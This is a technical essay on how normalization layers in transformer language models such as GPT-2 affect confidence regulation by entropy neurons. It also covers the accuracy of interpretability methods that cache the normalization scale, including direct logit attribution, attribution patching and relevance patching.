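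*Towards Verifiable Transformers* covers a newer design, though not a larger one. Its GPT-2-sized model uses a version of attention that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. After LayerNorm was removed, the model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, fell from 57.2 to 52.5, whereas most GPT-2 models got worse on The Pile. But the extra fine-tuning may account for part of the improvement, according to the paper, and Wikipedia articles contain far fewer unusual tokens than The Pile's code. In the same project, a model trained from scratch with a substitute for LayerNorm did worse than the one whose LayerNorm was removed after training.

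Baroni and colleagues also cite Zhu and colleagues as confirmation that language models can work without normalization. Zhu and colleagues replaced each normalization layer with tanh(αx), applied to each entry separately, where α is a learned number. This removes σ but doesn't put a constant scale in its place. Before the learned gain, the output can't exceed 1 in size, however large the input, whereas the LN-free XL had no such limit when it failed on The Pile.

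Newer models with extreme outliers would be a harder test. Fine-tuning made the length of GPT-2 Medium's first-token vector similar to the others within 500 steps, but that vector was only about seven times as long to begin with. In the LLaMA2 models, a constant scale would initially be much less accurate for the exceptional tokens, and the models would have to change more before a constant could work.

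## What the final normalization does for confidence and output size

Removing the computed scale raised GPT-2's loss only slightly, but the variation in σ had a function in the original models. Part of that function is at the final normalization, where certain neurons lower the model's confidence in its next-token prediction by increasing σ.

Only the unembedding comes after the final normalization, so a change in σ there has a simple effect. Leaving the learned gain and bias aside, the logits are

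z = W_U x/σ

where x is the centred stream vector after the last block and W_U is the unembedding matrix. A larger σ shrinks every logit by the same factor. The tokens keep their order, but the gaps between them narrow and the probabilities become more even.

Suppose only two tokens are plausible and their logits are three apart. The higher one gets a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 95.3%. If σ is 20% larger, the gap shrinks to 2.5 and the probability falls to 92.4%. This raises the loss by 0.03 if the favoured token is correct and lowers it by 0.47 if the other one is. The larger σ therefore reduces the average loss if the favoured token is wrong more than about 6% of the time.

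### How a neuron can change the scale and little else

A neuron here is one unit in the hidden layer of an MLP. When active, it adds its output weights, a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation to the residual stream. Most neurons in the last MLP affect the prediction by raising some logits and lowering others, but an entropy neuron does this very little. It is named after the entropy of the output distribution, −Σ p ln p, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.

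Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out how these neurons act in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix maps 768 numbers to 50,257 logits. A singular value decomposition splits the 768-dimensional space into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the matrix amplifies it. The values drop sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th direction, so the last dozen or so directions form an effective null space, where even a long vector adds almost nothing to any logit.

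Entropy neurons write almost entirely into this space. Their output makes the stream longer and so increases σ, which shrinks all the logits. If a neuron's vector is at right angles to the rest of the stream and 66% as long, the stream's length grows by a factor of √(1 + 0.66²), or about 1.2, which is enough to produce the drop from 95.3% to 92.4%.

To find candidates, Stolfo and colleagues computed the cosine between each neuron's output weights and each token's row of the unembedding, then took the variance of these cosines across the vocabulary. A low variance means the neuron shifts all logits by about the same amount, which leaves the probabilities nearly unchanged. They selected six neurons in GPT-2 Small's last layer with low variance and unusually large output weights. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so neurons that keep them are probably useful.

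### The same neurons with and without a cached scale

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation n with its average n̄, a procedure called mean ablation. If w is the neuron's output weight vector, the final stream vector becomes

x′ = x + (n̄ − n)w

They then measured the average absolute change in loss in two ways. One recomputed σ from x′, as the real model would, and the other kept the scale cached from x. (They call the results the total effect and the direct effect, whereas Baroni and colleagues use "direct effect" for a measure that recomputes the scale.)

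On 25,600 tokens of web text, the two measurements showed no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, so a cached scale worked well for typical single neurons in the last layer. The measurements differed widely for the six entropy neurons, which act mainly through σ, and in some cases the cached scale captured only a small fraction of the full effect.

The share of the effect that depends on σ is one minus the ratio of the cached-scale effect to the full effect. For entropy neurons, this share was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2-7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, may explain some of the difference. Of two otherwise identical versions of a small Pythia model, the one trained with dropout had a more pronounced null space. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that this makes entropy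 neurons more common, though models trained without dropout may have them too.

### What the variation in σ responds to

The activity of these neurons depends on the text, so the final σ carries information about the text. Neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small's last layer is one of the strongest. Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average and compared the loss on each token before and after. The neuron slightly increased the loss where the model was right and prevented much larger losses where the model was confidently wrong. In one example, the model gave "otherapy" a high probability after "Mes", but the text continued differently. The neuron was active there and reduced the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2-7B behaved similarly.

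Repeated text gives a clearer case. Stolfo and colleagues took passages of 100 tokens and placed a copy after each one. GPT-2 Small can predict most tokens in the second copy from the first, so its loss and entropy fall. When they capped neuron 2378 at its average activation from the first copy, entropy on the second fell by up to a further 70%, though the absolute drop was small because entropy was already low. Without the cap, the neuron increased σ, which made the model's predictions less confident.

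They also traced the signal that activates the neuron. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it. Forcing one such head to attend only to the first position sharply reduced the neuron's activation. Doing the same to two more heads brought the activation close to its level on unrepeated text. With a constant final scale, the neuron would still respond to the repetition, but σ wouldn't change.

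Models can also adjust their confidence without relying on σ. Stolfo and colleagues found token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. This moves the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequency distribution. These neurons act on the logits directly, so freezing the scale preserves that effect.

### The neurons in models with a constant scale

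The LN-free models provide a second test. Baroni and colleagues ranked the neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 Medium by the size of their output weights divided by the variance measure above. Neurons 1083, 1108 and 3144 ranked highest in the original, vanilla and LN-free models. They mean-ablated each of these neurons on 1,000 text sequences.

In the original model, ablating any of the three neurons increased the loss, and neuron 3144 had the largest effect. The effects were much smaller in the vanilla model and disappeared in the LN-free model. Ablating all three together in the original model lowered the entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%, as expected if they mainly regulate confidence.

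The LN-free result follows almost directly from the arithmetic. The neurons still have large output weights and still write mainly into the null space, but a vector there can affect the output only through σ, which is now fixed. The result therefore confirms that these neurons had depended on the final scale, in agreement with the cached-scale experiment.

It is harder to explain why ordinary fine-tuning weakened the neurons in the vanilla model, which still has all its normalization layers. In their forum post, Baroni and colleagues say they have no good explanation. Fine-tuning slightly shrank the null space in the smaller models, which may have contributed, but it left the null space of GPT-2 XL unchanged.

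The neurons also matter less in larger GPT-2 models. The singular values fall off more gradually there, so the null space may be less clearly defined. Baroni and colleagues also report that ablating the top three neurons together affected confidence differently in the original XL than in the smaller models. It is unclear how XL differs, because they describe a rise in confidence there, and the fall in entropy they measured in Medium is also a rise in confidence.

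### Are LN-free models overconfident?

A model that loses a mechanism for lowering its confidence should become more confident, and Baroni and colleagues report that their LN-free models did. For GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 in the original to 2.53 in the LN-free version, which is like going from a choice among about 17 equally likely tokens to a choice among about 13.

More confidence is a problem only if accuracy doesn't rise with it. Expected calibration error measures this mismatch as the average absolute difference between a model's confidence and how often it is right. In the LN-free Medium it was 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points. The paper prints the original model's error as 0.0019, but this is almost certainly a typo for 0.019, because the 95% confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020. If so, the error rose by a factor of 1.8, rather than the 18 implied by the printed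 figure.

Another way to check for overconfidence is to compare the loss with the entropy. If we multiply all the logits for a token by a factor s, the slope of the loss at s = 1 is

dL/ds = Σ pⱼzⱼ − z_y = L − H

where z_y is the logit of the correct token, L is the loss on that token and H is the entropy. If the average loss is higher than the average entropy, shrinking all the logits a little would reduce the loss, so the model is overconfident overall. The following table applies this to the figures that Baroni and colleagues give for GPT-2 XL on The Pile-filtered.

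| GPT-2 XL | Loss | Entropy | Loss minus entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.542 | 2.396 | 0.146 | 0.022 |
| Vanilla | 2.540 | 2.358 | 0.182 | 0.022 |
| LN-free | 2.568 | 2.381 | 0.187 | 0.025 |

All three models are somewhat overconfident on this text. The vanilla model has the lowest entropy, so fine-tuning alone made XL more confident than fine-tuning with a constant scale did. Fine-tuning alone also accounts for most of the increase in the gap between loss and entropy, although the calibration error rose only in the LN-free model. The constant scale therefore has at most a small effect on XL's confidence. For Medium, the published comparison is with the original model rather than the vanilla one, so fine-tuning may also account for part of Medium's much larger fall in entropy.

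Baroni and colleagues doubt that the lost entropy neurons explain all of the overconfidence. Ablating the top three in the original Medium model lowered the entropy by about 0.09, roughly a quarter of the 0.33 difference between that model and the LN-free one. Weaker entropy neurons could account for some of the rest.

They tested this more directly on GPT-2 Small by ablating the top three neurons in the vanilla model to see whether it would then match the LN-free one. The entropies matched, at about 2.785, but the losses still differed by about 0.06. Two models with the same entropy are equally confident on average, so the confidence of the one with the higher loss is less justified. Some of this difference must come from something other than these three neurons. They suggest that attention layers and MLPs may estimate uncertainty less accurately when their input vectors vary more in length.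 The slides for *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* still list the cause of the overconfidence as an open question.

### Entropy neurons in newer models

Work on newer models has found neurons with similar weights, but it is less clear that they act through σ. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, looked for them in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi-1.5 and Pythia-1.4B by selecting neurons that affect all logits about equally and write mostly into the null space. In Llama-3-8B, these neurons had smaller output weights than other neurons, whereas in GPT-2 they have unusually large ones. A neuron with small output weights needs a very high activation to change σ much.

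Tighidet and colleagues tested prompts that contradict what the model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". Ablating the selected neurons made the models copy from the prompt somewhat more often. In Phi-1.5, 2.5% of the answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's own knowledge switched to the prompt's version, compared with 0.3% after ablating random sets of neurons. The shift for Llama-3-8B was 6.2%.

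The final scale can't explain these switches in Llama-3-8B, because the models always chose the token with the highest logit, and dividing every logit by the same number doesn't change which one is highest. In models whose final normalization has a learned bias, σ can occasionally change the order, because the bias isn't divided by it. The neurons must have changed the logits directly, so the experiment shows that they affect copying but provides little evidence about whether they regulate confidence through σ.

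Entropy neurons also don't seem to explain why chat-tuned models differ in confidence from their base models. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and chat-tuned models from the Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B families. The entropy neurons were largely the same in both, so they concluded that these neurons weren't responsible for the difference in confidence. This is good evidence that chat training doesn't create a new set of entropy neurons, though the same neurons could still become more or less active.

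### How the final normalization controls the size of the output

Entropy neurons adjust confidence token by token. The final normalization also sets the overall size of the logits during training. Kanavalau and colleagues, who developed the gated method of removing normalization, describe this role in three propositions about the component of the loss gradient along the final stream vector x. This component determines whether a small training step makes x longer or shorter.

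According to the first proposition, the final normalization removes this part of the gradient. If α is any positive number and ε is zero, then

LN(αx) = LN(x)

Doubling x also doubles σ, so the logits and the loss stay the same. The slope of the loss along x is therefore zero, and training can't reduce the loss just by making x longer.

Entropy neurons do change the logits, because they turn x towards the unembedding's null space as well as making it longer. After normalization the vector has its usual length, but more of it lies in that null space and less in directions that affect the logits. Stretching x without turning it would leave those proportions unchanged.

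The second proposition describes what happens without the final normalization, when the logits are a fixed linear function of x. If the correct token has probability p and its logit is higher than every other by at least m, then

⟨∇L, x⟩ ≤ −(1 − p)m

The left side is the slope of the loss as x is scaled up. It is negative whenever the correct token has the highest logit, so training makes x longer and the model more confident. Kanavalau and colleagues call this "logit chasing".

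For the two tokens that are three logits apart, the slope is −0.047 × 3, or about −0.14, when the favourite is correct. When the favourite is wrong, a case the proposition doesn't cover, the slope is 0.953 × 3, or about 2.86, which is a much stronger push in the opposite direction, towards a shorter vector. Over many such cases, the two pushes cancel if the favourite is wrong 4.7% of the time, which is the probability the model gave to the other token. So on text with real uncertainty, cross-entropy doesn't have to make the logits grow forever. The model still has to learn the right size, and rescaling x is an easy way to reduce the loss whenever the model is underconfident.

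When Kanavalau and colleagues trained small models on TinyStories and gradually removed the final normalization without replacing it, the logits grew rapidly. Gradient sizes throughout the network also depended mainly on whether a model still had its final normalization.

Their third proposition concerns the penalty that they use as a replacement, λ(σ − s)², where s is a fixed target. Ignoring ε, its slope as x is stretched is

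2λσ(σ − s)

This is positive when σ is above the target and negative when it is below, so training moves σ toward the target. With λ at 0.1 and a target of 15, the penalty balances the upward push of 0.14 when σ is only about 0.05 above the target. In the TinyStories experiments, the penalty strongly suppressed logit growth and removed most of the difference in gradient sizes.

The auxiliary loss that Baroni and colleagues used has no fixed target. If σ drifted upwards for all tokens after they froze the final scale, the logits would have grown with it, which may be one reason their models are overconfident. Comparing their models' calibration with that of the gated models would test this.

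### Freezing the final scale and freezing the internal ones

In three of the four GPT-2 models, replacing the final normalization raised the loss several times as much as replacing an average internal one, which suggests that the final one matters more. With the gated method, replacing the 24 internal normalizations of GPT-2 Small raised the loss on OpenWebText by 0.046 relative to the vanilla model, and replacing the final one added another 0.010. In Medium, the final normalization added 0.017, about as much as the 48 internal ones together. In XL, it added 0.016 to the 0.035 from the 96 internal ones. In Large, replacing the final normalization as well lowered the loss by 0.005. These are single runs, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain.

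The final scale tends to vary less than the internal ones, but even a small spread can be useful to the model. If σ is 5% above average at a token, the 95.3% in the earlier example falls to 94.6%, and an adjustment like that at the right tokens reduces the loss. The CV measures how much σ varies, but not whether the variation follows the model's uncertainty.

Ignoring any learned bias, an error in the final scale multiplies all the logits by the same factor, which changes the tokens' probabilities but not their ranking. An error in an internal scale changes the input to an attention layer or an MLP. Because these layers are nonlinear, the error can change which positions a head attends to or which neurons fire, and therefore which token ranks highest.

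A researcher who caches the final σ will therefore miss most of the effect that GPT-2 Small's entropy neurons have on the loss, but very little of their effect on the ranking of the tokens. There is less evidence about internal layers. Stolfo and colleagues tested only the last MLP because no later layer could interfere, so they could not tell whether neurons in earlier layers use an internal scale in a similar way.

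To make a model more linear, one can keep the final normalization and retrain the model so that the other normalizations use constants. The model then divides by a computed σ only once per token, just before the unembedding, and entropy neurons can still act on that scale. This was also the most stable setting in the experiments by Kanavalau and colleagues.

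## How far a frozen scale misstates a component's effect

A cached scale reproduces the original run exactly, however much σ varies between prompts. But researchers usually use it to estimate a component's effect, and removing the component would have changed σ.

### The error at the final normalization

Let r be the centred stream vector at one token after the last block, and let c be the part of r that one component wrote. Let w be the unembedding weights for one word in the vocabulary, with the learned gain folded in. The model computes σ from r, and would compute σ′ from r − c. The component's direct effect is the logit with c present minus the logit with c removed:

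direct effect = w·r/σ − w·(r − c)/σ′

Any learned bias appears in both terms and cancels. Direct logit attribution uses the cached σ in both places, so everything except c cancels too:

attribution = w·c/σ

Subtracting the second from the first gives the error:

direct effect − attribution = w·(r − c) · (1/σ − 1/σ′)

The first factor is the readout of everything in the stream except the component. This readout is usually far larger than the component's own, so even a tiny change in σ can matter.

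Suppose σ is 10, and c is at right angles to the rest of the stream and has 20% of the stream's length. Removing c leaves √(1 − 0.2²), or about 98%, of the length, so σ′ is about 9.8. If the rest reads out as 150 before the division and c as 5, the attribution is 5/10 = 0.50. The direct effect is 155/10 − 150/9.8, or about 0.19. Ignoring a 2% change in the scale therefore makes the attribution more than two and a half times the direct effect. This error would occur even if σ were exactly 10 at every token of every prompt.

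The error also depends on the component's direction. The table keeps the same lengths and readouts but varies the cosine between c and the rest of the stream.

| Cosine between c and the rest | σ after removal | Attribution | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 10.42 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| −0.1 | 10.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 9.80 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 9.60 | 0.50 | −0.13 |
| 0.3 | 9.22 | 0.50 | −0.78 |

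A cosine of 0.1 is enough to reverse the sign. Removing that component would raise the logit, although its attribution is positive.

It might seem that the problem goes away for small components, which hardly change σ. But their own contributions are small too. For a component at right angles to the rest, with a fraction f of the stream's length, the error as a share of the attribution is roughly

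½ f² · w·(r − c) / w·c

If a stream consists of 400 orthogonal components of equal length that contribute equally to a logit of 16, each has an attribution of 0.04. Removing one lowers σ by only about 0.125%, but this raises the remaining logit of 15.96 by 0.02, so the direct effect is 0.02. The attribution is therefore twice the direct effect, even though the cached scale is almost exactly right. A cached scale works well for a component that supplies a much larger share of the logit than of the stream's squared length.

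The exact direct effect takes little compute, since it needs only the stored vectors r and c, not another run of the model. One reason to use attributions anyway is that they sum to the full logit. In the right-angle example, c has an attribution of 0.50 and the rest has 15.0, which gives the full 15.5. The direct effect of c is 0.19. The direct effect of the rest is 13.0, because removing it would shrink σ to 2 and leave a logit of 2.5. These direct effects sum to only 13.2, so they don't divide the full logit among the components.

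### The measured error in GPT-2 Small

Baroni and colleagues compared the two quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from The Pile-filtered. They measured effects on the logit of the correct next token and divided the average absolute error by the average absolute direct effect.

| GPT-2 Small | Error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
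| Vanilla fine-tuned | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
| LN-free | 0.00% | 0.00% to 0.00% |

In the original model, the typical error is about half the size of the typical effect. The vanilla model's error is higher, but the intervals overlap so much that fine-tuning may have made no difference. The LN-free model's error has to be zero because σ and σ′ are the same constant. This zero doesn't make the original model's attributions any more accurate.

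These figures are ratios of two averages, so the heads and tokens with the largest effects and errors count the most. Baroni and colleagues chose this measure because they found no consistent ratio of error to effect across samples. A simple correction, such as shrinking every attribution by a third, therefore wouldn't work. They don't report whether the error changes which heads rank highest, which researchers often want to know.

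Measuring the error on a single logit probably makes it look larger than it would for many practical questions, because adding the same number to every logit changes this measurement but not the probabilities. For example, if the rest of the stream contributes −30 to every logit, a 2% fall in σ moves them all by about −0.6 without affecting the prediction. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* subtracts the average logit to avoid counting such shifts, but the formula that Baroni and colleagues give doesn't include this step.

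Many studies instead measure the difference between two logits, such as those of two names that could complete a sentence. The error formula still applies, with w replaced by the difference between the two tokens' weights. In the right-angle example, suppose the rest of the stream reads out as 150 for the correct token and 120 for its rival, while c adds 5 to the correct token and nothing to the rival. The attribution is again 0.50, but the direct effect on the difference is now about 0.44. If c also adds 4.5 to the rival, the attribution falls to 0.05 and the direct effect is about −0.01. Using a logit difference therefore reduces the relative error for components that separate the two tokens, but can increase it for components that raise both.

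The rescaling usually matters even less for probabilities, because it multiplies all the logits by the same factor. If there are two plausible tokens and the correct one has a logit three higher than the other, a 2% fall in σ increases the correct token's log probability by only about 0.003. The same fall would increase a logit of 15 by 0.3.

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison for logit differences or probabilities. In the closest evidence, Stolfo and colleagues found that a cached final scale works well for estimating the change in loss from ablating typical last-layer neurons. This is consistent with the arithmetic, but they tested single neurons rather than whole heads.

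### How a component is removed

The formulas above assume zero ablation, which deletes the component's output. Mean ablation tends to disturb σ less, as does resample ablation, which substitutes the component's output on unrelated text.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* compares zero, mean and resample ablation on a head in the last block of Pythia-160M. Attention and the MLP run in parallel in each block of this model, so no later layer processes the head's output before the final normalization. On the 2% of tokens where the head added most to the correct logit, zero ablation lowered σ in every case, mean ablation in 98.75% and resample ablation in 90.66%. For another head in the same block, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head's attribution was positive, as in the lower rows of the cosine table.

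Part of what looks like self-repair is therefore only rescaling, which offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. The paper treats this figure as a rough indication, and in places describes it as a share of the self-repair instead. (Its direct effects use the original scale, so they are what Baroni and colleagues call attributions.)

If rescaling cancels 30% of an attribution, the direct effect is the remaining 70%, and the error is 0.3/0.7, or 43%, of the direct effect. That is close to the 49% in GPT-2 Small, although the models, tokens and ways of averaging all differ.

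### Patching and its shortcut

Direct effects leave out everything a component does through later layers. Researchers use activation patching to include those effects. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* illustrates the method with a pair of prompts. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the right answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, replaces one internal vector with its value from the clean prompt, lets the rest of the model run as usual, and measures how far the logit difference moves back towards "Mary".

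This recomputes every later σ, so it contains no freezing error, but each replacement needs its own run of the model. Attribution patching estimates all of them from two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes gradients. If f is the logit difference and a is the vector to be replaced, the estimate is

∇f(a_corrupted) · (a_clean − a_corrupted)

This is the change that would occur if f were a straight line with the slope it has on the corrupted prompt. Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold speed-up for all the heads and positions of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. He found the approximation decent for small vectors such as head outputs and bad for large ones such as the whole residual stream. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two more ways the approximation fails and misses important components, but it still beat the other fast methods they tried.

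Normalization was an obvious suspect. An ordinary gradient does take account of changes in σ, but only for very small changes. Stretching a vector leaves its normalized version the same, so the gradient ignores any part of a replacement that points along the existing stream. Suppose the clean and corrupted vectors have the same length and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. Before the final normalization, the corrupted vector gives a logit difference of −3 and the clean one gives +3. The true change is 6. The gradient estimate is

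3 − 0.6 × (−3) = 4.8

which is 20% too small. A cached scale would give exactly 6, because the two vectors have the same σ. It can be badly wrong when a researcher deletes a component and exactly right when they swap one full vector for another of equal length.

Nanda called LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" for this reason. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, the forum version of Heimersheim's paper, lists attribution patching among the methods that LayerNorm makes awkward. Attribution patching should work better in a model without LayerNorm because this nonlinearity is absent.

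Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 John-and-Mary prompts. They patched the residual stream before each block of the original, vanilla and LN-free versions of GPT-2 Small, and compared the estimates with activation patching. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over all token positions in the vanilla model and subtracted the same sum for the LN-free model, so a positive difference would mean that removing normalization made the estimates more accurate. The difference averaged −0.026 over the twelve layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so the average is indistinguishable from zero.

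They concluded that the errors probably come from other nonlinearities, such as those in attention and the MLPs. This is reasonable, but they tested only one task on one small model. The two prompts differ in a single name, so the clean and corrupted streams may point in nearly the same direction at most positions. If their cosine were 0.9, the gradient estimate in the example would be 5.7, only 5% too small, so removing normalization would not improve it much. Fine-tuning may also have made other parts of the LN-free model harder to approximate, which would hide any improvement from removing normalization.

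### Holding the scale fixed in the backward pass

Relevance patching makes attribution patching more accurate without retraining the model. It leaves the forward pass unchanged but treats certain quantities, including σ, as constants in the backward pass. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes these rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining predictions that divides an output among its inputs so that the shares add up to the output.

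Making every component of the final residual stream 1% larger leaves the logits the same, because layer normalization divides the increase out. If we multiply each component by the ordinary gradient of a logit, the products therefore add up to zero, so they can't divide the logit among the components as attributions do. If we hold the normalization scale σ fixed when taking the gradient, the products add up to the logit.

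Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and relevance patching with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts of the same kind. The table gives the correlations for six of their eight models, rounded to two decimal places, with attribution patching first.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
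| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

The improvement is large almost everywhere except in attention outputs, where ordinary gradients often did well already. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, even the better estimates are mediocre. A correlation is also unaffected by the overall size of the estimates, so it would be perfect even if every estimate were half as large as it should be.

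The fixed scale may not explain the gain from relevance patching, because the method also holds part of the activation function constant. GPT-2's MLPs use an activation function of the form x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) rises from 0 to 1, and relevance patching fixes Φ(x). Jafari and colleagues applied both rules together in every model and didn't test either alone. Since removing normalization brought no improvement in Baroni and colleagues' experiment, the activation rule seems the likelier source of the gain, at least for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. Running relevance patching with only the normalization rule would settle the question, as would applying the activation rule to the LN-free models, which are public.

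### Finding circuits with a fixed scale

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used relevance patching to find the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They held the RMSNorm scale, the attention weights and part of the activation function constant in the backward pass. To check the result, they replaced all the other neurons with their averages in the original model, which recomputes σ as usual. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb almost completely.

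Integrated gradients, a slower method, needed more neurons for the same result. It averages ordinary gradients at several points between two activations, so σ changes from point to point. The comparison shows that a fixed scale is good enough to identify the important neurons, but choosing the top 200 requires only a good ranking, so the individual scores could still be very inaccurate.

For whole heads and MLPs, relevance patching loses its advantage over attribution patching with ordinary gradients. On a public benchmark for finding circuits, where 0 is a perfect score and random selection gets 0.74, both methods averaged 0.08 on Llama 3.1, and the best version of integrated gradients averaged 0.10. Relevance patching beat ordinary gradients on some tasks and lost on others, although Arora and colleagues describe it as the best method on this benchmark.

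Two comparisons of relevance patching with integrated gradients reach different results on how much the choice of method matters. Li and Subramani (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026) applied both methods to six tasks in five models. The two methods' scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. For each task, they also built a circuit with each method from the components that recurred across examples. The two methods' circuits shared 23% of their combined components, or 16% when the units were neurons. Integrated gradients' circuits for two different tasks overlapped more than this, at 56% by the same measure.

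In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), by contrast, the two methods agreed on 44 of the top 50 neurons in Pythia-1B. All 18 neurons in the final circuit were among the top 35 on both lists. The study pooled scores over many examples of one grammatical task and compared only the highest, where agreement should be easiest. Li and Subramani's rank correlation covers every component, including the many that have little effect.

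Neither comparison isolates the effect of freezing σ, because relevance patching also holds other quantities constant. Together they suggest that different methods identify the same strongest neurons on a simple task but may disagree on a longer list of components.

### Testing attribution graphs on the original model

An attribution graph also holds σ at its cached values, but it estimates components' effects on one another as well as on the output. In their perturbation tests, Ameisen and colleagues did not determine how much of the mismatch with the original model came from the frozen scale.

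Arora and colleagues tested their own graphs by steering neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and recomputing every scale. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Tracing the answer, "Austin", gave 257 high-scoring neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4.

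Five of the six groups changed the model's top prediction in a way that matched their supposed role. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. The "state" group didn't change the top prediction. The researchers also tested a single "say a capital" neuron on 50 such questions. In most of them, steering it could switch the top answer from the capital to the name of the state.

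These results are good evidence that the graph identified real steps in the computation, even though it treated σ as constant. They don't show much about how accurate the graph's numbers are, because the researchers chose the multiplier for each group and checked whether the answer changed. To measure the error that comes from freezing, one could steer each neuron twice, once with the later scales cached and once with them recomputed, and compare both changes in the logits with the graph's prediction.
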